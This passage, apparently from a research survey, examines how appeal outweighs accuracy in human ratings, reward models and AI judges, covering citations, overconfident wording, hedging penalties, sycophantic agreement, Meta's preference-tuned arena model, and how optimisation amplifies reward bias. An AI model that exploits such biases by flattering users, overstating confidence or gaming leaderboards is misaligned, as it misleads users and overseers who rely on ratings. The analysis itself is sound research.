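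Most senders exaggerated more as the game went on. Only 10 of the 66 sent their least exaggerated message after their most exaggerated one. In some sessions the instructions called the senders "lobbyists". At first, these senders' biases affected their messages more than the other senders' biases did, but the difference had disappeared by the last round. Minozzi and Woon suggest that each sender may allow for the exaggeration seen so far and then add a little more.

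A receiver who averages the two messages is not harmed if the senders exaggerate equally in opposite directions. If the target is 20 and both exaggerate by 40, the messages are −20 and 60, and the average is right. But if one exaggerates by 70 and the other by 30, the messages are −50 and 50, and the average is off by 20. Receivers did choose numbers close to the average, and they became worse off over time as the messages moved apart. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, again found that exaggeration increased until communication broke down, although senders still conveyed more information than theory predicted.

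A later experiment by the same researchers had better results for the audience. In *The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon, 2019), senders wrote one after another, and the number of senders and their biases varied. Receivers learned as much from one sender as from two, whether or not the two were competing, and in every case they learned more than theory predicted. The senders seem to have exaggerated in a simple way that the receivers recognised and corrected for.

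### Snow reports and research papers

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know what an honest claim would have been. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, could estimate this for ski resorts, which publish their own figures for fresh snow, because the US government estimates snowfall independently. Across 56,402 reports from 437 resorts between 2004 and 2008, resorts claimed an average of 1.40 inches a day, while a government model estimated 1.22.

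That gap alone proves little, since resorts are built where snow falls. But resorts also reported 0.24 inches (about 22%) more snow on weekends than on weekdays, though natural snowfall doesn't depend on the day of the week. The government model showed no significant weekend difference. After Zinman and Zitzewitz controlled for its estimates, the resorts' weekend excess fell to around 0.18 inches and was borderline statistically significant. Most resorts seem to have reported much the same way all week, while perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more on weekends.

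Resorts exaggerated more where they had more to gain or less to lose. The weekend excess was about 0.14 inches larger at resorts with expert slopes, whose customers care most about fresh snow, and larger by a similar amount at resorts that did not offer refunds to skiers who gave up after one run. This fits the theory that a seller exaggerates until it would lose more than it would gain by adding another inch. It remained unclear whether nearby competitors reduced or increased the exaggeration.

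In January 2009 a popular snow-report site began letting skiers post their own reports from the slopes through its phone app, and the weekend excess in reported snowfall disappeared. Zinman and Zitzewitz call this evidence only suggestive, because other technology, such as slopeside webcams, was also spreading. Data on website visits in their 2012 working paper suggested that skiers were suitably sceptical of weekend figures.

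Scientists also compete for attention. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to measure how boldly scientists write. A bold abstract may simply report a strong result, so they compared abstracts describing the same work. For each of 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they extracted the methods and results and had a language model write 30 abstracts from them, in styles from cautious to visionary. Another model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30. Its judgements matched the majority of human annotators in 88% of the pairs the annotators checked.

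The conference's reviewers did not give higher scores to papers with bolder abstracts. But each extra point of boldness, on a scale from about −4.7 to 4.5, was associated with about 24 more citations, after controlling for reviewers' scores, subfield and year. An extra point in the average reviewer score was associated with 89 more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that boldness mattered less to reviewers because they read the whole paper, while most other people see mainly the abstract. Some of the extra citations may have another cause, since authors may write more boldly about work whose importance reviewers underrate. On a cruder measure, in which a model directly rated each abstract for overclaiming, higher ratings were associated with fewer citations, but Qiu and colleagues put little weight on these ratings because they clustered so tightly.

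Boldness rose sharply after 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They sorted 2,000 recent papers into ten groups by boldness and estimated how much of the text in each group was AI-generated. The estimate was 9% in the least bold group and 21% in the boldest. The same method found almost no AI text in older papers, however bold, so boldness alone does not explain the estimates. Two thirds of the AI-written styles were also bolder than the original abstracts, and cautious styles were harder to produce. These results make it plausible that the tools contributed to the rise, but do not establish that they caused most of it. The estimates describe groups of papers, and authors who like bold prose may also be the ones who use AI.

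### Why the findings differ

Resorts and laboratory senders inflated their numbers, while Serra-Garcia's writers did not make more false statements when they were seeking clicks. The medium probably explains part of this difference. Someone who reports a single number can make it more appealing only by changing it, but a writer with three sentences can leave out the sample, choose a livelier angle and address the reader directly. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, raise the concern that number scales may push people in experiments to exaggerate when they otherwise would not.

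The writers also knew they were taking part in research, and Serra-Garcia accepts that people posting on their own accounts may feel freer to distort. Yet headlines about the same papers in news stories, blogs and tweets were rarely inaccurate either (at most 4%). Language models mostly answer in free text, so the freelancers are the closer comparison. Optimising for appeal might first affect what a model's answers leave out.

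The evidence on rivalry is mixed for a different reason, which is that the markets studied differ. Moore's buyers compared four advisers with little information except how confident each one was, so the advisers competed almost entirely on appeal. Ski resorts are often a long drive apart, and skiers who feel cheated can complain about snow that everyone can see.

Audiences also differ in what they can correct for. A reader who expects an inflated number can discount it, and Casella, Kartik and colleagues found in *Communication in context* that competition can change what people commonly understand a message to mean. But a reader can adjust for a missing fact only if they suspect it is missing. People also need feedback to learn how much to discount. Skiers see the snow within hours, whereas someone who rates two AI answers may never find out which was right.

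## What human raters prefer when they compare two answers

Raters may choose the correct answer most of the time even if they never find out which one was correct. Their votes record only which answer they preferred, so researchers have to infer the reasons to learn how often appeal outweighs accuracy.

### Separating appeal from accuracy

The cheaper method uses votes that people have already cast. Researchers measure features of both answers, such as length or the number of citations, and estimate how well a difference in each feature predicts the winner. They usually do this by extending the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, use a version that amounts to

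P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …).

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the answers, each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If the models are equally strong and the coefficient for length is 0.3, an answer one unit longer wins about 57% of the time, since sigmoid(0.3) is about 0.57, compared with 50% if the coefficient were zero. A unit is usually a step on a rescaled measure, not one word or one citation, so comparisons between different collections of votes are rough.

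This method can cover thousands of ordinary answers, but it finds only correlations. Longer answers may win because raters mistake length for effort, or because the extra sentences contain something useful. Researchers can add more features to the analysis to tell these explanations apart, but a feature they did not think to measure could still explain the preference.

Researchers can instead edit one feature and hold the rest fixed. In the rice example, they could delete "According to FAO data" from the false answer, India, and show the edited pair to a new group of raters. If raters were randomly assigned to the two versions and India's share of the votes fell from 60% to 50%, the citation would have added about ten percentage points. But that result would apply to one phrase in one pair, and would not show how often citations change raters' choices between answers that models normally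 write. Many features are also hard to edit alone. For example, making an answer sound less certain often makes it shorter and less informative too.

### Citations that people do not check

Citations are useful for this research because anyone can open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

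Users favoured answers with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model split the answers into separate claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. By the formula above, one more unit of either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and some were attached to claims that went slightly beyond what the source supported, which a user could discover only by reading the source.

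These users were not voting carelessly. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties. Length also influenced users less on simple factual questions, where its coefficient was 0.156, compared with 0.334 overall. Even their mild dislike of answers that cited Wikipedia may have been sensible, because some of the losing answers had used it for questions about current events.

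In a side experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena with and without web search, and hid the citations, so they could not sway users. Over 544 comparisons, neither version won significantly more often, but users preferred the one with search for factual questions. They may have recognised better information, but they may also have been impressed by the precise dates and figures that the version with search tended to supply, which look authoritative whether or not they are right.

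### What expertise and checking change

SciArena is a similar website for questions about scientific literature, and its voters are researchers. The first 102 had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour's training. Zhao and colleagues found that voters favoured answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavoured answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). Voters also favoured longer answers, but less strongly than in three public arenas (0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33).

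Expertise may explain the difference, but the two websites also differ in other ways. SciArena removes bold type and bullet points, and gives both models the same retrieved passages. Zhao and colleagues also put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so the contradicting ones may account for part of the penalty. Presentation matters to experts too. After examining 200 votes comparing OpenAI's o3 with other leading models, the same researchers attributed o3's success to detail and coverage, but also to professional terminology and a clear structure.

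Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, went back to 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to one paper score 0, three to one paper and one to another score about 0.8, and citations to four different papers score 2. When an answer's lead in diversity was one standard deviation larger, its chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

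That second result seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations, probably because the two analyses controlled for different things. Hou and colleagues controlled for diversity and for how much content an answer had that its rival lacked, so their estimate applies to answers that add citations without adding sources or substance. Length also no longer had a significant effect in their analysis, perhaps because the researchers had been choosing longer answers mostly for their content.

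Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a second collection judged by annotators with PhDs. These experts again preferred more diverse but fewer citations. They also penalised answers by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of mismatches, which are numbered citations with no entry in the reference list or entries that the text never cites. Readers can spot mismatches without opening a source, so the penalty shows that experts notice careless referencing but doesn't show that they verify claims. Length had the largest effect in this collection, at 21 points, but the sample is small and all the answers came from the same two models.

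These results suggest that expert voters don't reward irrelevant citations and pay less attention to length. Either expertise or the ability to check could explain this, because the experts had both the training and access to the cited sources. Users of Search Arena could presumably follow the links too, so access alone may make little difference to voters who lack the knowledge or patience to use it.

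Instructions to raters can reduce the influence of some kinds of appeal, such as length. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human ratings, tell raters to slightly prefer the shorter answer when they consider two answers tied. Raters can follow that rule without effort, but a rule favouring the answer with better-supported claims would require them to open every source.

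### Confidence and hedges

Raters can miss errors even when they are told to check facts, especially in a confident answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of answers from several models. One instruction told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious and uncertain tone. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

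Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found them in 2.2%. In the cautious answers, the researchers found errors in 12.5% and the crowdworkers in 7.1%. So by the researchers' count, the assertive answers were about twice as likely to contain an error, yet the crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Each rate probably rests on 60 answers or fewer, since the sample covered five styles of answer. But the 22-point gap on assertive answers is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

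Other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality and tended to give higher scores to answers that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation is hard to interpret because the instruction to be cautious changed the substance of the answers as well as their tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make the remaining answers shorter, so raters who marked such answers down may simply have wanted more help. In a separate test with no instructions about tone, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less.

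People seem to dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for hedges such as "I think" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Plain texts won slightly more often than emphatic ones.

A model can therefore satisfy raters by leaving out hedges, without adding expressions of certainty. Readers may take a plain statement as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an assistant's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened emphatically, and nearly as often when it opened plainly. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to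 look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Some of the penalty for hedging may be deserved. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If the hedged texts in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, even a rater who cared only about accuracy would have chosen them less often. The comparison of win rates did not control for this, although *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also give lower scores to correct answers that contain a hedge. The wording of the hedge probably matters too, since people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments disliked advisers who sounded unsure but did not dislike advice that stated odds.

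Accurate hedges are useful to readers. In a longer version of the capital-cities game, players learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had been right to rely on the assistant. When it was emphatic only about correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five emphatic errors in the first 20 rounds. Those players still made the wrong decision 14% of the time in the last 30 rounds, although the assistant's wording had become reliable again. A third group, which saw five correct answers with needless hedges instead, recovered almost completely. In this game, a little overconfidence did more lasting damage than a little excess caution, whereas the preference datasets reward overconfidence more than caution. However, each group had only about 25 players.

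### Agreement with the user

Agreement with a user is harder to study because the user may be right. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs or preferences. Using only these labels, they correctly predicted 71% of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

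Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of winning, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also won more often when the other features were equal. Raters rewarded both truth and agreement, but we can't tell from this result which they would prefer when the two conflict. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so if it missed a false statement that pleased the user, the regression would count the win as a reward for agreement alone.

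The same researchers then tested the conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user's false belief and two replies, one correcting it with an explanation and the other endorsing it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the raters could not look anything up and the false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. It was also easy in one respect, since the raters were judging somebody else's mistake, while a user who votes in their own conversation may already believe the false claim.

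People who are unsure of an answer can be persuaded to accept either a true or a false one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, usually GPT-4.5, prompted to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the last discussion was about a question the student had been unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's original choice. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% of the time when arguing for a true one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

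Students who felt they knew the subject were harder to mislead. Each student first discussed a question they had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them in that discussion, it persuaded them 84% of the time with true claims and 57% with false ones. This comparison combines two experiments. Prior knowledge seems to have helped these students much as expertise helped SciArena's voters.

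A third experiment tested whether students learned whom to trust. After four discussions, the assistant argued for a false answer to a question that the student had confidently got right. When students had been told the correct answer after each earlier discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. Across all conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while a message that only named the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17%.

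These three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates from one university, and the smaller two could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the truth. The students also heard only one side, whereas a rater comparing two answers might notice that they disagree and look more closely. And the assistant was instructed to persuade, which is different from being trained with persuasion as its reward. But raters, like the students who could not tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, rarely get feedback on whether they chose correctly.

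### Votes on public leaderboards

Public votes also produce rankings that companies advertise. The best known is LMArena, or Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's *llama 4*, cited an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the experimental version's expressive style and emojis.

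The arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions.

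In the arena, the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also did poorly with experts, ranking second from the bottom of the 38 models on SciArena in January 2026. The difference between the two versions' results makes it plausible that style won the experimental version many votes, but Meta may have changed more than style. The rankings also don't show whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate.

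Leaderboards can correct for style by using length and formatting as the features d in the extended formula above. They then rank models by their strengths s, which leave out the part of each win that those features predict. Suppose a model beats a rival 58% of the time and its answers are one unit longer. With a length coefficient of 0.33, as in Search Arena, two equally strong models with that difference in length would produce the same result, so the correction would remove the whole lead. That lead is worth about 57 points on the Elo scale that arenas use, where 400 points means odds of ten to one. The correction can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others.

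The correction covers only the features on its list, so a model can still gain from emoticons, compliments or agreement with the user if nobody counts them. It can also take away some of the credit a model deserves for substance, when its answers are longer because they contain more of it. And it changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the same votes will still reward length unless the developer makes a similar correction during training.

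## What reward models learn from those ratings

A reward model learns from raters' choices without access to their reasons. Developers now mostly use automatic checks to reward mathematics and code. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) still finds reward models valuable for open-ended tasks such as counselling. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose training as dependent on them.

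### Why surface features predict votes

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one true and one false answer, and only one answer in each pair cites a source. The true answer has the citation in 800 pairs. The raters can't check the facts, so they choose the answer with the citation 70% of the time. The true answer then wins 620 of the 1,000 votes, which looks like a modest preference for truth.

Now let a reward model give *a* points for being true and *b* points for having a citation. To match the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula, it needs

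sigmoid(a + b) = 0.7 where the true answer has the citation, and

sigmoid(a − b) = 0.3 where the false answer has it.

The only solution is a = 0 and b ≈ 0.85, so the reward model gives no points for truth. If half the raters had looked up the facts and always chosen the true answer, the two probabilities would be 0.85 and 0.65, giving a ≈ 1.18 and b ≈ 0.56. Truth would then count about twice as much as a citation.

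This calculation works only because 200 of the false answers had the citation. If every citation had been on a true answer, the votes would determine only the sum a + b. A reward model that scored only citations would then fit the votes exactly as well as one that scored only truth. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference ratings can leave an irrelevant feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, and that a larger sample does not solve this.

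Disagreement among raters does less harm than a bias many of them share. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% in a well-known set of ratings from Anthropic. Random errors shrink all the score gaps without favouring appealing answers or accurate ones, but a shared habit, such as trusting citations, does not average out.

A reward model inherits a bias if the raters favoured the feature, as they did in the 1,000 pairs. It adds a bias if the raters chose for a better reason but the model learned to reward something that happened to accompany it. For example, if every rater checked the facts but all the true answers also had citations, the model could still learn to reward citations. That seems more likely than learning to reward truth, because a citation is visible in the text, while judging truth takes knowledge. Better raters would remove an inherited bias but not necessarily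 an added one.

### Confidence and hedges

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a claim of confidence by itself raises an answer's score. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test that labels one answer in each pair as better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. Before the question, they added an instruction to give a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They chose high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3.

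When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher. They did this for answers labelled as worse as well as for good answers, where it would be reasonable. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before. The main results cover two models from 2023 and 2024, but Leng and colleagues found the same bias, to varying degrees, in all the others they tried. The bias was subtler without the instruction, so the unusual format may account for part of it. Ordinary training data rarely contain such ratings, which suggests that the reward models had generalised from confident wording.

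In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested how five reward models score hedges in ordinary language. The company Skywork built three of them by applying the same training procedure to different base models. One of these, here called Skywork-Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was DeBERTa, an older, weaker model.

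The researchers took questions with known answers, on subjects from arithmetic to law, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers. Ideally, a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. The reward models usually scored plain correct answers above hedged ones. But hedging made a correct answer 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to outscore a plain wrong answer. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 27.1 for Skywork-Llama and 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On arithmetic problems, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

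This wording may exaggerate the problem, because few people want an assistant to sound unsure about simple arithmetic. But that does not justify the models' scores for wrong answers. When both versions of an arithmetic answer were wrong, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time.

A reward model might still penalise hedges less when it ranks a wrong answer first. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noting which label earned the highest score. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a label. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama, 0.18 for the Skywork model of the same size built on Qwen, and almost zero for DeBERTa. The scores therefore carry only a little information about when confidence is justified.

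At least the direction of this bias probably comes from the raters, since Zhou and colleagues found that human raters also preferred hedged texts less often. The size of the bias in raters and in reward models is hard to compare because the texts in the human ratings differed in more than the hedge.

### Length, formatting and agreement

Older reward models favoured long answers, but some newer ones have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model pad them from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. DeBERTa, an older reward model, scored the original correct answers above wrong ones 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the padded ones 83.7% of the time. All four newer models scored the correct answers above wrong ones less often after padding, with the rate falling from 81.2% to 56.2% for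 the Allen Institute's model and from 75.2% to 67.7% for Skywork-Llama.

Those newer models learned from data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. Some of the penalty for length may be deserved, since padding rarely improves an explanation. But fixing a bias toward one feature can also shift the bias to another. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model overconfident.

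RM-Bench, another public test, covers length and formatting together. Its creators wrote each correct and each wrong answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bold type. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the "easy" pairs give the more elaborate style to the correct answer and the "hard" pairs give it to the wrong one. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both, and random choice would get 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives these results, in percent:

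| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, built on Gemma 2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, built on Llama 3.1 (70B) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 (8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

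The earlier Skywork model did worse than chance on the hard pairs. A reward model in a newer paper, *Patterning in Practice*, also did, getting 42.4% of them right.

Reward models can also favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model had ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one on 24% of questions for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, 31% for Skywork-Llama, 58% for the Allen Institute's model and 63% for DeBERTa. Because the models had ranked the correct answers first without the suggestion, better knowledge alone would not solve the problem.

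### Biases that raters probably did not supply

The order of options in a question can affect a reward model's accuracy, and raters are very unlikely to have taught it this bias. When a mathematics question listed four possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. The difference was 7.5 points for the Qwen-based model of the same size. Skywork trained both models on the same 26 million pairs, so the base model must account for much of the gap between them.

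*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models built on Llama and Gemma and traces some of their value biases to the pretraining of those base models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models built on different base models had different strengths, even when the base models came from the same family.

Fein and colleagues found a weaker effect of writing style. For each of ten language models, they measured how much an answer's wording resembled that model's typical wording rather than the others'. These measures correlated with the scores of all five reward models, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the strongest cases. Public rating collections contain many answers from the same families of models, so a reward model may have learned to reward a familiar style. Raters may also have liked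 that style, in which case the reward models partly inherited the bias from them.

Pairwise ratings can't express everything raters want. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model with a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A psychologist comparing two replies may not object to an "Okay" in one of them, but has no way to say that most replies shouldn't begin with it.

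Fein and colleagues and Leng and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same edited answers, so their results cannot show how much of any one bias came from the raters.

### How often reward models pick the correct answer

Despite these biases, the best reward models usually choose correctly. Skywork-Llama scored 86.5% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, while the earlier models in the same comparison, some of them much larger, scored 42% to 63%.

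Better ratings seem to explain much of that progress. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model. Filtering by AI judges without human guidance raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Reversing the labels on pairs that the filtering had rejected also helped. These results suggest that many public ratings favoured the worse answer and that reward models learned the error.

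The most direct test of factual accuracy is part of RewardBench 2, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* lists as not yet saturated. The test has 475 real user questions, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. Skywork-Llama chose correctly on 84.6% of them and its experimental version on 87.9%. The best score in Malik and colleagues' own table was 87.2%, from an AI judge with 72 billion parameters. Ranking the accurate answer above three inaccurate ones is harder than ranking it above one. If the three comparisons were independent, a score of 84.6% would mean getting about 95% of them right.

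Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate, kept only the answers on which both labels agreed, and spot-checked the results. Both models could therefore label a convincing falsehood as accurate, and the filter was more likely to remove doubtful cases, where appeal might matter most. Some of the wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors, whereas a policy in training would produce errors that had already scored well.

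Skywork-Llama's high scores are consistent with its heavy penalty for hedges. RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not expressed confidence, and most ordinary pairs do not compare a correct hedged answer with a confident wrong one. A developer who relied only on these benchmarks could miss the bias.

### AI judges as a second audience

Hou and colleagues found that AI judges gave more weight to citation diversity than human raters did. They had four open models judge the SciArena pairs that researchers had voted on. When an answer's lead in citation diversity was one standard deviation larger, the models were 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to choose it, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers. The researchers could open the sources, but the models had to take the citations at face value.

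The judges also differed from one another. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while length had no significant effect on the human votes. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, showed almost no preference on length but strongly disfavoured answers with many citations. All four gave more weight than people did to content that the rival answer lacked. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions.

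Confident wording also influences AI judges. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four judges and two reward models on questions about values, such as the importance of family. Without information about the user, the models tended to favour long and confident answers. When told the user's values and preferred style, they tended to follow the style if the two conflicted. The answers differed in values and style rather than in facts, so confidence could not have been a sign of factual accuracy.

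Stronger judges resist elaborate style much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities. On RM-Bench pairs whose wrong answer was more elaborate, GPT-6 chose correctly 90.1% of the time and JEV 76.6%. GPT-6 was less reliable at recognising its own mistakes. When it chose the wrong one of two answers, it stated a confidence of at least 90% in between 25% and 41% of cases, depending on the test.

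Reference material appears to make judging facts easier. When Li and colleagues supplied evidence for short factual answers, JEV came within about two points of GPT-6. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge had to work out the answer itself. On long prose without references, every language model judge they tested performed close to chance but was still confident. This evidence is indirect because the answers judged with references were different from those judged without them. A direct test would show judges the same elaborate wrong answers with and without the evidence, and count how many they still chose.

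Access to facts also helps only if it affects the score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several rewards designed to measure factual accuracy and found that they rewarded length, format or brevity instead. One, KnowRL, looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but open-ended questions do not come with a title, so the lookup contributed nothing to the reward for those questions. Another, FactGRPO, ranked its own model's answers above those of other methods only because the others failed its format check.

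## How optimisation enlarges a small preference for appeal

When a reward model scores a wrong answer slightly above the right one, the damage depends on how often the model already gave each answer and how strongly training optimises for reward. Shapira and colleagues work out this relationship for a policy that fully maximises the standard objective, which is average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training only approximates that policy.

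### How a score changes an answer's frequency

The best policy for the objective is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z.

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. No other policy does better, because the objective equals

(log Z)/β − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

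For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(β × the gap between their scores). In the rice example, where raters favoured India by 60 to 40, the gap is log 1.5, so training multiplies the probability of India relative to China by 1.5^β. This factor grows with the optimisation pressure, from 1.5 at β = 1 to 2.25 at β = 2 and about 7.6 at β = 5.

Suppose an appealing wrong answer scores 0.5 more than the right one. A reward model would learn this gap if about 62% of raters preferred the wrong answer. With β = 2, training multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by exp(1), or about 2.7. If the model starts out giving the wrong answer 20% of the time, the ratio rises from 20:80 to about 54:80, so the model ends up giving it about 40% of the time. If it starts at 2%, it ends at about 5%. The table shows the wrong answer's final frequency under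 this and stronger optimisation pressure.

| Starting frequency | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

At β = 2, the same bias adds about 20 percentage points where the model was unsure and only 3 where it was nearly certain. Knowing the answer therefore protects a model well against moderate pressure, but under very strong pressure, at β = 10, a once-rare wrong answer becomes the usual one.

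The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that a researcher can measure in an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If g is that measure, then its average changes by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z, which is approximately β · Cov(g, r) when β is small.

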